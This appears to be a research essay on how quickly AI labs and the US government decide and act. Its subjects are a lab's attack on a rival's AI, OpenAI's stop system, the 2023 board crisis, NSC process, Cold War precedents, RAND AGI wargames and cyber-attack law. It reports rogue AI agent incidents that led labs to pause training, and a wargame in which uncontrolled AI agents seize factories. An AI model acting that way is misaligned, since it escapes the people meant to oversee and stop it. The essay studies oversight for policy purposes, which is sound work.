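Carrying out a stop has become very fast. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure is the execution time, E in the condition given earlier, and excludes the time taken to decide. Such a system would have made no difference on June 27, because the staff on call chose to let the test continue. OpenAI eventually aims to stop severe cases without waiting for a person to decide.

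Anthropic's decisions are harder to date. In early September the company revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Yet on August 19, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) cited Anthropic as saying that its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's own pause had probably begun by then, since it lasted several weeks. Public statements can therefore be a poor guide to when a company makes a decision.

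Anthropic later delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had postponed it by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, so there is no triggering event from which to measure how long the decision took. He had publicly called for slower AI development in September, more than two months before the announcement. He could have been pressing for the delay since then, or he could have decided on it in a single day in November.

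In the same announcement, Amodei said Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful. If the company applied this rule to a decisive AI capability, the wait would take about a third of the 40 days the invented laboratory has for all its decisions.

### Why stopping is easier than attacking

The pauses show how quickly a company can stop its own work. An attack on others would probably need much more discussion, partly because a director who is still unsure will probably delay it to ask for more evidence. By contrast, an OpenAI employee who is still unsure about a severe alert after 30 minutes should stop the run.

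A company can also reverse a mistaken pause more easily than anyone could undo the destruction of a rival's data. A pause requires no outsider's consent, and after the summer OpenAI began writing clearer rules on who may order one. An attack would require outside consent and would not have such rules.

The decision to restart a training run may be the better comparison because people must approve something risky based on evidence. OpenAI took eleven days to restart in September, and in the summer its largest planned run was still on hold more than five weeks after the July 19 alert. Both periods include engineering work as well as deliberation. But restarting a run is legal and familiar, and the same reviewers would probably have many more questions about an attack.

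A company might approve an attack faster than a pause. Pauses are expensive and help competitors, so managers have reasons to argue against them. OpenAI said that its new safeguards came at "great cost", and experts estimated that it spent $4 million to $15 million on computing just to investigate the July incident. An attack would remove the competitors if it succeeded. A chief executive who believed that a rival was about to build something catastrophic might tell only a handful of people and get their agreement in an evening. Even then, any engineer needed for the operation could refuse or report it.

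### When the state wants the system

A company can also refuse the government, which then has to persuade it, force it or find another supplier. Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, but the partnership broke down in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted access to the company's software for "all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted on limits on mass surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons, and weeks of negotiation failed, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*.

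Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum and then designated it a supply chain risk, which Fox News describes as barring federal contractors from using its products. President Trump also ordered every government agency to stop using them. Anthropic sued, and on April 8 a federal appeals court rejected its plea against the designation. As of April 17, however, the lawsuit was continuing and Trump's broader order was on hold.

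By that date, at least 48 days had passed since the February breakdown, not counting the weeks of negotiation before it. The fictional laboratory has less time than that for all its decisions. The government's methods also did not bring the Pentagon closer to unrestricted use of the models. A supply chain designation can punish a company and frighten others, but it keeps contractors from using the product the military wanted.

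The delay in an emergency may be shorter than the dispute suggests. The dispute concerned general limits on use, and a company that refuses to allow mass surveillance might quickly agree to one specific operation its leaders thought necessary. Relations with the rest of the government also continued. Before the April 17 White House meeting, both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from other departments' interest in Mythos, and one official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic. Even within the Pentagon, the National Security Agency was already using Mythos.

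But an attack on a rival's AI projects could easily raise the same objection, since AI agents that choose and disable targets might count as an autonomous weapon. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued in April that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". But as long as the model runs on Anthropic's systems and Anthropic's engineers know how to operate it, the government still needs the company's cooperation or a legal way to compel it. The Pentagon signed a contract early, but this dispute still broke out after the two had worked together for seven months.

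## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning him, the staff or the company's largest investor. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back. No other sudden decision by an AI company's board is as well documented, largely because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, later sued the company and most of the people involved had to testify.

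### Who controlled OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that could offer investors a limited return, and the nonprofit's board kept control of it. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Microsoft received a minority stake but no seat on the board.

A nonprofit has no owners, and its directors are supposed to serve its mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the court that such a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI's bylaws made this easy because a majority of directors could remove any other director by signing a document, without a meeting or notice.

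The employees had no vote but a lot of money at stake. Many held equity, and the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a share purchase that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist during the crisis, estimated in 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

### How the directors reached a decision

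The board had six members in the autumn of 2023. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the chairman, worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

Sutskever said in a deposition in October 2025 that for at least a year he had considered replacing Altman. He had not planned it, because most of the board was friendly to Altman. Then three directors left for unrelated reasons, and four of the six board votes to remove him became possible. Sutskever had also discussed the idea "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. Murati complained in testimony that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

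The outside directors already had doubts. Toner testified that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over*). McCauley described lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises. Toner said the move to dismiss Altman began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns.

The three outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo, based mostly on screenshots from Murati, and sent it to them in a self-deleting email. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions.

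The final phase seems to have lasted several weeks, since it overlapped with two events in October. Altman reduced Sutskever's role at the company, and Toner published a paper that criticized OpenAI and praised its competitor Anthropic. Altman and Sutskever discussed asking her to leave the board, and Sutskever at one point supported the idea. The essayist Gwern argued that her removal would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint more allies (quoted in Willison, 2023). With five directors left, Altman and Brockman would have needed only one more vote. If Gwern is right, the directors also had limited time to act, and might have lost their chance by waiting for better evidence.

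Some of the evidence against Altman was weak. The memo accused him of misleading Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. Sutskever admitted in 2025 that he had only her word for this and had not asked the company lawyer involved. He had not thought to interview the other people the memo named. He thought the board had rushed because its members had little board experience.

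*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on November 16 all four directors signed a document approving Altman's dismissal. They told him the next day. The formal step took almost no time, though Sutskever had thought about the problem for a year and the group had deliberated for weeks.

### Five days in November

At about noon in California on November 17, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had dismissed him. Within about an hour, the board announced the decision publicly, accusing Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it but giving no examples. The directors made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman quit within hours, and three senior researchers followed.

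Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no warning either. He testified that he asked directors for specific reasons for Altman's removal and could not get a clear answer, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Within 24 hours Microsoft had a plan to hire OpenAI's executives and much of its staff, The American Bazaar reported. Altman gathered advisers and lawyers at his house in San Francisco. McCauley heard that he and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

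The remaining executives met the board that weekend and warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission to benefit humanity. The directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge, but practical obstacles ended the talks almost at once. By Saturday evening the board had reportedly agreed in principle to resign, but a deadline passed without a deal.

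On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati wanted to rehire them, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Nadella responded by hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new research group at Microsoft. He testified that he wanted to stop them from founding a company or joining Google or Musk.

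Microsoft's offer gave the rest of the staff another place to work. On Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Murati signed first, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an account of the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026).

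The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday, November 21. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their board seats, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

### The outside review and the competing accounts

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on December 8. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, read more than 30,000 documents and finished in March 2024. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but no full report. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the directors had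 acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

This review should be read with some caution because the new directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. Its account of the motive does fit what Toner said at the time, when she denied that the board had wanted to slow OpenAI's work (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). But trust and safety are hard to separate completely. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures, and directors can't judge whether a model is safe if they can't rely on such information.

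Altman testified in 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive anyone, ABC7 News reported. Nadella suspected "jealousies". In a complaint reprinted by HackerNoon, Musk blamed Altman and Microsoft for forcing the directors out and choosing compliant replacements. Texts shown at the trial confirm that Nadella and Altman discussed new directors. The judge dismissed Musk's claims in May 2026 after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict did not settle who had forced out the board.

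Murati's role is still disputed. In June 2026 she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not moved quickly to bring Altman back. 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) also reported Toner's view that Murati had been waiting to see which side would win, without realizing that the outcome depended on her.

The old board skipped an inquiry that later took a law firm about three months. The directors of the hypothetical laboratory have only 40 days for everything, so they could not investigate their evidence this thoroughly before acting. They could still check the most important claims, just as Sutskever could have called the company's lawyer in an afternoon.

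### Formal authority and the power to make a decision hold

OpenAI's directors had formal authority over the company in November 2023, but within three days they lost the power to make their decision hold. A board has that power as long as the people it depends on keep cooperating. The company's value lay mostly in the knowledge of its staff and in computers that Microsoft supplied. Once Microsoft offered to employ the staff, the directors faced the prospect of controlling a company with almost nobody in it.

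The board could dismiss Altman without the consent of the employees or Microsoft, so neither was a veto point in the usual sense. They could undo the decision, but only after the board had made it. A list of required signatures would have omitted them and made the board look much stronger than it was.

The directors did not foresee this. WilmerHale found that they had expected the dismissal to ease the company's internal problems, and Sutskever testified that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. A week of private talks with Nadella and the senior executives might have corrected these expectations, and it would have given the directors time to prepare an explanation and find a chief executive who would support them. Even Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence for the dismissal, had not committed to defending it.

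Still, a slower and more open process might not have worked. Altman might have heard about the talks and used the time to remove Toner or win back Sutskever. Secrecy let the directors reach a vote but left them with almost no allies once the vote became public, and they may have had no way to get both the vote and the support.

### How far the comparison goes

Dismissing a chief executive differs from using a decisive AI capability in ways that affect how long the decision takes. It was legal, everyone on the board knew how to do it, and the directors did not have to choose a target, test a method or ask whether a foreign government would retaliate. The few weeks they took are therefore a poor estimate of how long a board would need to approve an attack, though the episode does confirm that the formal vote need not take more than a day.

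The possibility of an employee revolt is more relevant to the invented case, but its importance depends on how long the act takes. OpenAI's employees organized within three days of Altman's dismissal and won his return within four. The operation in the invented case takes 20 days, so engineers who learned of it on the first day could stop it long before the end. If it took an hour, they could protest only afterwards, which wouldn't restore a competitor's data. Altman's dismissal was also public from the start, whereas an attack might involve a dozen people who had all agreed to it.

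In 2023 the staff supported a popular chief executive against directors most of them barely knew. If a chief executive like that wanted to use a decisive capability, loyal staff might also help carry out the order, and directors who tried to stop it could lose their seats, as Toner and McCauley did. The crisis is probably better evidence about whether a board can restrain its chief executive than about how fast it can approve an attack. It is also only one case, in which a large investor was ready to hire the entire staff.

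### OpenAI's governance since

When the review ended in March 2024, Altman returned to the board and three new directors joined it. OpenAI also adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created more board committees. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at the company, testified that she had worried because the directors who replaced the old board lacked its safety experience. At the end of 2024, OpenAI told her it would dissolve her team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence.

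OpenAI's current structure dates from its October 2025 restructuring, and a memorandum with California's attorney general records the OpenAI Foundation's rights over the business, Stokel-Walker reports. The old board's authority rested on the company's own documents, so the memorandum gives the attorney general more standing to object if the company ignores the Foundation's rights. But a court case would probably take much longer than the four days it took staff and Microsoft to reverse the board's decision.

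The new rules do less to address the pressures that decided the outcome in 2023. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that directors who sit on both boards may be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Microsoft, the employees and other investors together own most of the company. OpenAI's staff has grown to about 4,500, which might make a revolt harder to organize, but a board that dismissed Altman today would still need most of those employees to keep working.

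## How the White House deliberates in a crisis

A laboratory that wanted the government to decide would probably contact a cabinet secretary or the national security adviser, the president's chief aide on foreign and military affairs. The proposal would then go to the National Security Council (NSC), which Congress created in 1947 to advise the president.

### The ordinary path

The current rules come from *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), a memorandum President Trump issued on his first day back in office. A proposal normally starts in a Policy Coordination Committee, a working group of assistant secretaries under an NSC staff member. It works out the options and learns what each department thinks of them. The Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, then checks that the analysis of the options is sound. It might notice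 that nobody has asked the Treasury what an attack on Chinese data centers would do to financial markets.

The question next goes to the Principals Committee, where cabinet members agree on advice for the president. The committee has a consensus when every voting member present supports the same option or formally abstains, and it can then settle lesser matters itself. A single formal objection sends the question to the full NSC, which the president chairs. Cabinet members therefore cannot veto a decision, because an objection only passes it up to the president, who can overrule them all.

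The national security adviser has more influence over how fast the White House deliberates. The adviser calls the Principals Committee's meetings, sets the agenda and chooses who attends, and may leave people out to protect a secret. The memorandum does not list the national cyber director as a regular participant at any level, so Sean Cairncross, who holds that post and ran the White House response to Mythos, would need an invitation.

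The memorandum sets no deadline for moving a proposal from one level to the next. Ordinary policy reviews often take months, but in an emergency the same committees can all meet within a day.

Presidents can also skip the committees. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, arranged the president's 1972 visit to China on a secret trip that most of the State Department knew nothing about. Kissinger later served as secretary of state and national security adviser at the same time. Marco Rubio now holds both jobs too, and President Trump formally made him national security adviser in September (Curtis 2026, *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor*). Rubio can chair the Principals Committee and speak for the State Department in the same meeting, so the two offices don't have to negotiate, but the president hears one fewer independent opinion.

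Slattery, Pamuk and Landay (2026) report in *White House to replace National Security Council’s Europe chief amid broader shake-up* that the NSC has played a smaller role in Trump's second term. They thought staff changes in June might restore some of its influence. Ynet's *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026) reports that the reduced staff left fewer experts to shape policy on Iran. The White House bypassed the usual planning between departments, which raised concerns about coordination with the military and Gulf allies. The current White House could therefore probably approve an attack on a rival's AI projects much faster than the formal path suggests. But the departments would still have to carry out the order, and might find problems that the working groups would have caught earlier.

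### Six days in October 1962

On October 14, 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Analysts identified them the next day, and President Kennedy saw the pictures on the morning of October 16. He called together about a dozen advisers, later known as the Executive Committee, or ExComm. He chose the members himself and included some who held no cabinet post, such as Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow.

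| Date | What happened | State of the options |
|---|---|---|
| October 16 | Kennedy sees the photographs, and the advisers meet twice | Most of the talk is about air strikes; Defense Secretary Robert McNamara raises a blockade in the evening |
| October 17 | The advisers meet without Kennedy, who keeps a campaign engagement | Several versions of a strike and a blockade compete |
| October 18 | New photographs show sites for longer-range missiles; some advisers compare a surprise strike to Pearl Harbor | By night most of the group prefers a blockade |
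| October 19 | The military chiefs press Kennedy to attack; the advisers split up to write detailed plans and criticize each other's | Both plans now have specific steps |
| October 20 | Kennedy returns early from a campaign trip and hears both cases | He favors a blockade, with a strike in reserve |
| October 21 | An air force general says he cannot promise to destroy every missile | Kennedy confirms the blockade |
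| October 22 | Kennedy tells the public | He calls it a quarantine, because a blockade is an act of war |

If Kennedy had decided on the first day, he would probably have chosen to bomb the missile sites in Cuba. On his secret tapes of the meetings, he says on October 16 that "we're going to take out these missiles", and leaves open only whether to also attack airfields and other targets. That December, he told television interviewers that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act in the first 24 hours. He might still have changed his mind before an attack, since the air force needed time to prepare and he wanted more photographs first.

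The days of argument during the Cuban missile crisis were valuable because bombing Cuba was more dangerous than Kennedy and his advisers knew. Some of his advisers expected an air strike to lead to an invasion, and Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons that could have destroyed an invasion force. There were about 42,000 of these troops, several times the American estimate.

The discussion also turned vague preferences into usable plans. On October 16 the idea of a blockade had almost no detail, but by October 20 the advisers had worked out which cargoes to stop, what to say to Moscow and what to do if the missiles stayed. They had some help from the armed forces, which had begun updating plans for a blockade, an air strike and an invasion at the start of the month.

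Kennedy could not have deliberated for much longer, because construction was advancing at the missile sites. By October 21, newspapers also had most of the story and were holding it only because he had asked them to. He did most of his deliberating before he told allied governments anything.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

President Truman took 130 days to respond to the Soviet atomic test, counting from his public announcement of it on September 23, 1949. He had to decide whether to start an urgent program to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Lewis Strauss proposed the program on October 5 to his fellow members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. Truman had apparently not heard of such a weapon before that month.

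The commission first asked its advisory committee of scientists, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, for its opinion. Eight members met on October 29 and 30, and all opposed an urgent program. They gave the bomb a better than even chance of working within five years, but doubted that the United States needed it. They also warned that making its fuel would use reactor capacity needed for ordinary atomic bombs, and recommended building more ordinary bombs instead.

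Six of the scientists wrote that nobody should ever build the weapon, because its destructive power had no natural limit and it would mainly kill civilians. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi also objected to the weapon, calling it evil, but they wanted Washington to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because other countries could detect a large test.

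Within six weeks of the announcement, the scientists had given Truman an estimate, a moral objection and an alternative. The five commissioners then split three to two against the program. On November 19 Truman referred the question to a special NSC committee of Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman.

The full committee met only twice in the next ten weeks, on December 22 and January 31. Johnson favored the bomb, Lilienthal opposed it, and the first meeting went so badly that Acheson dealt with them separately afterwards. By then a senator had revealed the secret on television. Johnson also sent Truman a paper from the military chiefs without showing it to the committee first, and in January Truman told an aide that it made a lot of sense.

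The special committee's main contribution was a compromise that all three men could sign, though Lilienthal still had serious doubts. It recommended finding out whether the bomb would work, leaving the decision on production for later, and reviewing American military strategy as a whole. They presented this to Truman on January 31, 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when they said yes, he replied that in that case "we have no choice".

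Truman would quite possibly have made the same choice about the hydrogen bomb in October 1949. Nobody seriously explored Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge not to develop it during the extra months, and the committee spent little of that time deliberating. The delay probably did little to slow the program, since nobody had a workable design until early 1951.

### Why one took days and the other months

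Kennedy's advisers worked on Cuba almost continuously, whereas Truman's committee went weeks at a time without working on the hydrogen bomb question. The visible deadline in Cuba explains much of the difference. In 1949 nobody knew when the Soviet Union might build a hydrogen bomb, so any one week of delay seemed harmless.

A process like Kennedy's would fit easily into the invented laboratory's 40 days, while one like Truman's would take more than three times that. The laboratory's proposal looks more like the hydrogen bomb in several ways. Scientists would disagree about whether the system works, some would object to it on principle, and the rival's progress would probably be hard to photograph. The government would also have no existing plans for this kind of attack.

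On the other hand, Truman was deciding whether to develop a weapon, while the laboratory already has a working system and an estimate that its lead will last until July. Officials might work as hard as Kennedy's advisers did if they believed that estimate, but if they thought it was a sales pitch, the proposal could easily stay with a working group all spring.

### Rehearsals for an AI crisis

RAND, a research organization that often works for the American government, has been simulating how the Principals Committee might handle a crisis involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at every intellectual task. By October 2025 it had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, such as Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven. RAND has now run "hundreds" of simulations, according to its *"Day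 After" AGI Games*.

A session lasts two hours and usually has ten to sixteen players, who do not need to prepare. In most published exercises, the players act as cabinet members and a facilitator acts as the national security adviser. The players discuss a crisis, receive worse news and then recommend what the president should do.

Because the exercises have a fixed length, they cannot measure how long a real decision would take. Players also receive options that are already written, which working groups and deputies would have to prepare in a real crisis. No president can reject the advice, and no lawyer has to sign anything. The exercises are more useful for finding out what people want to know before they choose, because a real committee might have to adjourn whenever someone asks for information that nobody has.

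Two Moonshots is the scenario closest to the laboratory's case. RAND had run it six times when Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) published *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. In the scenario, China first begins a $200 billion program to reach AGI within twelve months. An American company then announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for support.

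The players needed to know whether the technical claims were true and whether the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage. They wanted the government to be able to assess this quickly, which it could not do in the exercise. Players who thought being first would be decisive favored more aggressive action, which would mean "short-circuiting" the government's usual procedures. Players more worried about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. A real Principals Committee split this way would have to send the question to the president without a consensus.

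*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are taking over factories.

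The players' main difficulty in the first turn was that the possible responses were incompatible. They wanted to move forces to prevent aggression around Taiwan if China had attacked, but they wanted China's help with containment if AI agents had. They therefore looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centers. These steps let them act, but in effect postponed the choice between confronting China and working with it.

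The week between the turns passes in a moment, but a real investigation could take much longer than a week. The American government took 25 days to publicly blame North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, and about four months to formally name Russia's foreign intelligence service as the culprit in the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which came to light in December 2020. Officials may have been privately confident earlier in both cases, but they would probably want similar confidence before attacking anyone.

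In all four sessions, players also chose actions that the government had no good way to carry out. They wanted to shut down infected machines, but did not know which ones were most vulnerable or how to get the owners to cooperate. They wanted a private channel to Beijing, which would be hard to set up during a crisis. When they decided to counterattack the AI agents, they did not know how, and their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

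*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) covers ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. The players' first priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which a government has to build before an outbreak. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people misusing them.

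## Legal review and authorization in the United States

An American company that disabled a rival's computers would be committing a crime, but the federal government can sometimes do so legally. Federal law makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorization by sending it a program or command. A first offender can go to prison for up to ten years if the attack damages ten or more computers in a year, or for life if the offender recklessly causes a death. Attempts and conspiracies are also crimes, so executives who approved a failed attack could face charges.

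The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's ban on unauthorized access covers many computers abroad, including any whose use affects American commerce or communication. The servers of a Chinese laboratory with American customers would probably qualify. The act exempts law enforcement and intelligence agencies acting with lawful authority, but not companies, even if they are trying to prevent a catastrophe.

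A company could still take part in an attack that the government ordered. When a president approves a covert action, the law requires the president to specify whether anyone outside the government will help with it or carry it out on the government's behalf. The company's engineers could therefore probably run the operation, but only after the government had authorized it.

### The legal routes and their deadlines

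A covert action is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. To approve one, a president must issue a finding, a written determination that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. Until then, no agency may spend money on it. The rules are in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, and the Congressional Research Service (2019) confirms that they apply to covert cyberattacks.

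In an emergency the president can decide orally, as long as someone records the decision at the time, and must then produce the written finding within 48 hours. Congress doesn't vote on the finding, but its intelligence committees normally receive it before the operation starts. The president can restrict it to eight congressional leaders, known as the Gang of Eight, or tell no one in Congress beforehand. If no one is told, the president must later inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the lack of notice. The statute doesn't set a number of days for this.

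The armed forces can attack computers abroad without the presidential finding required for covert action. In 2018 Congress classed secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which the definition of covert action excludes. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, the president or the defense secretary must authorize such an operation, and it must serve one of several broad purposes, such as deterring cyberattacks or carrying out a military plan that either of them has approved. The U.S. Code also requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 48 hours after a sensitive operation. An attack on AI laboratories in a country at peace with the United States would almost certainly be sensitive, because that country might well retaliate.

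Military lawyers also review new weapons under international law. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for cyber weapons* requires the Pentagon to report the results of these reviews to Congress every quarter, and to report the use of an approved cyber weapon within 48 hours. A model trained to write software would not have had such a review, so the lawyers would have to do one from the beginning, which could easily take longer than any of the deadlines in the statutes.

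A president who wanted to bomb a data center would rely on the commander in chief's powers under Article II of the Constitution. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without asking it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice Just Security describes as binding on the executive branch, has developed a test for such cases. JURIST's *The Constitutionality of Operation Midnight Hammer* explains that the use of force must serve an important national interest and must not amount to "war" in the constitutional sense. The office decides whether the use of force amounts to war based on the expected nature, scope and duration of the fighting.

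Congress tried to limit this practice after Vietnam with the *War Powers Resolution* (1973). It requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities and to report to it within 48 hours afterwards. Unless Congress approves, the president must end the fighting within 60 days of the date the report was due or submitted, whichever is earlier. The president can take another 30 days if the troops need them to withdraw safely.

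The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) notes that some people read the resolution's 60-day limit as permission to fight for any reason during that time. That reading seems to conflict with the resolution's opening, which limits the president to wars that Congress has authorized and emergencies caused by an attack on the United States. If presidents keep using the first reading, the laboratory's 20-day operation would end long before Congress had to vote.

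It is also unclear whether a purely digital attack would count as hostilities. It would send no American soldiers into another country, and Congress has acknowledged that some military cyber operations fall short of hostilities. But the House report on the 1973 War Powers Resolution defined hostilities to include confrontations that pose a clear danger of armed conflict even though no one has fired. Disabling China's leading AI projects could create such a danger.

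| Route | What must come before the attack | What may come afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action | The president's finding, or a recorded oral decision in an emergency; normally notice to Congress | The written version of an oral decision, within 48 hours; in exceptional cases, notice to Congress |
| Military cyber operation | Authorization by the president or the defense secretary | Notice to the defense committees, within 48 hours if the operation is sensitive |
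| Armed force | The president's order; consultation with Congress where possible | A report to Congress within 48 hours; congressional approval if the fighting lasts more than about 60 days |

None of these routes requires a vote in Congress before the attack, and a determined president could complete the mandatory steps for any of them in a day.

Covert action and military cyber authorities are much less useful against an American rival. Covert action law applies only to conditions abroad, and a finding cannot authorize anyone to break a federal statute. The military's cyber authority is a poor basis for attacking a company in California. This gap is serious because the closest competitors of the leading American laboratories are currently one another. The government would have to stop a domestic project openly, by going to court, using its regulatory powers or asking Congress for a new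 law. The June order limiting Mythos to US citizens shows that officials can restrict an American model quickly. However, Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon shows that a company can challenge the government in court for months.

### The bin Laden raid

The CIA traced one of Osama bin Laden's couriers to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in August 2010. President Obama ordered a raid on April 29, 2011, about eight months later. Officials spent most of that time trying to find out who lived in the compound.

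Stephen Preston of the CIA and Mary DeRosa of the National Security Council, both government lawyers, knew about Osama bin Laden's suspected compound more than six months before the Pentagon's lawyers did. They could not openly ask the Pentagon for help, so they visited its two top lawyers, Jeh Johnson and James Crawford, the legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, with a supposedly hypothetical question about finding a very important target. On March 24, 2011, the White House let officials tell Johnson about the compound. Charlie Savage of the *New York Times* reported this account in *Before bin Laden Raid, Obama Administration's Secret Legal Deliberations* (2015), as reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News.

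The White House feared leaks and would not let the four lawyers consult their staff, so they did their own research and sent drafts by courier. Preston briefed the cabinet on April 12. When an official suggested on April 28 that Attorney General Eric Holder be told about the plan, the national security adviser refused. Holder learned about it the day before the raid, after the lawyers had settled every question.

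The lawyers' hardest problem was Pakistan's sovereignty, since international law generally forbids a country to use force on another's territory without consent. They relied on a disputed exception for governments that are "unwilling or unable" to deal with a threat. Nobody had used this exception before without first asking the government concerned, but the lawyers feared that if the United States asked Pakistan, Pakistani intelligence would warn bin Laden. They also believed that a president could choose to violate international law, but not domestic law, in a covert action.

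Preston concluded in his memo that the administration could wait until after the raid to notify Congress. The lawyers then discovered that Leon Panetta, the CIA director, had already told several members of Congress about the compound without asking the White House.

The legal work took 36 days, from Johnson's briefing to Obama's order. It probably delayed the raid very little, because commandos were training and analysts were still studying the compound during those weeks. The lawyers wrote their five memos only in the last days, mainly so they could later prove that they had worked out their reasons before the raid.

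A small secret group could review an AI attack about as quickly as the 2011 raid, but with more risk of error. The lawyers in 2011 understood what a raid was. Four lawyers with no technical staff might badly misunderstand what a new model would do inside a foreign network.

### Operation Glowing Symphony

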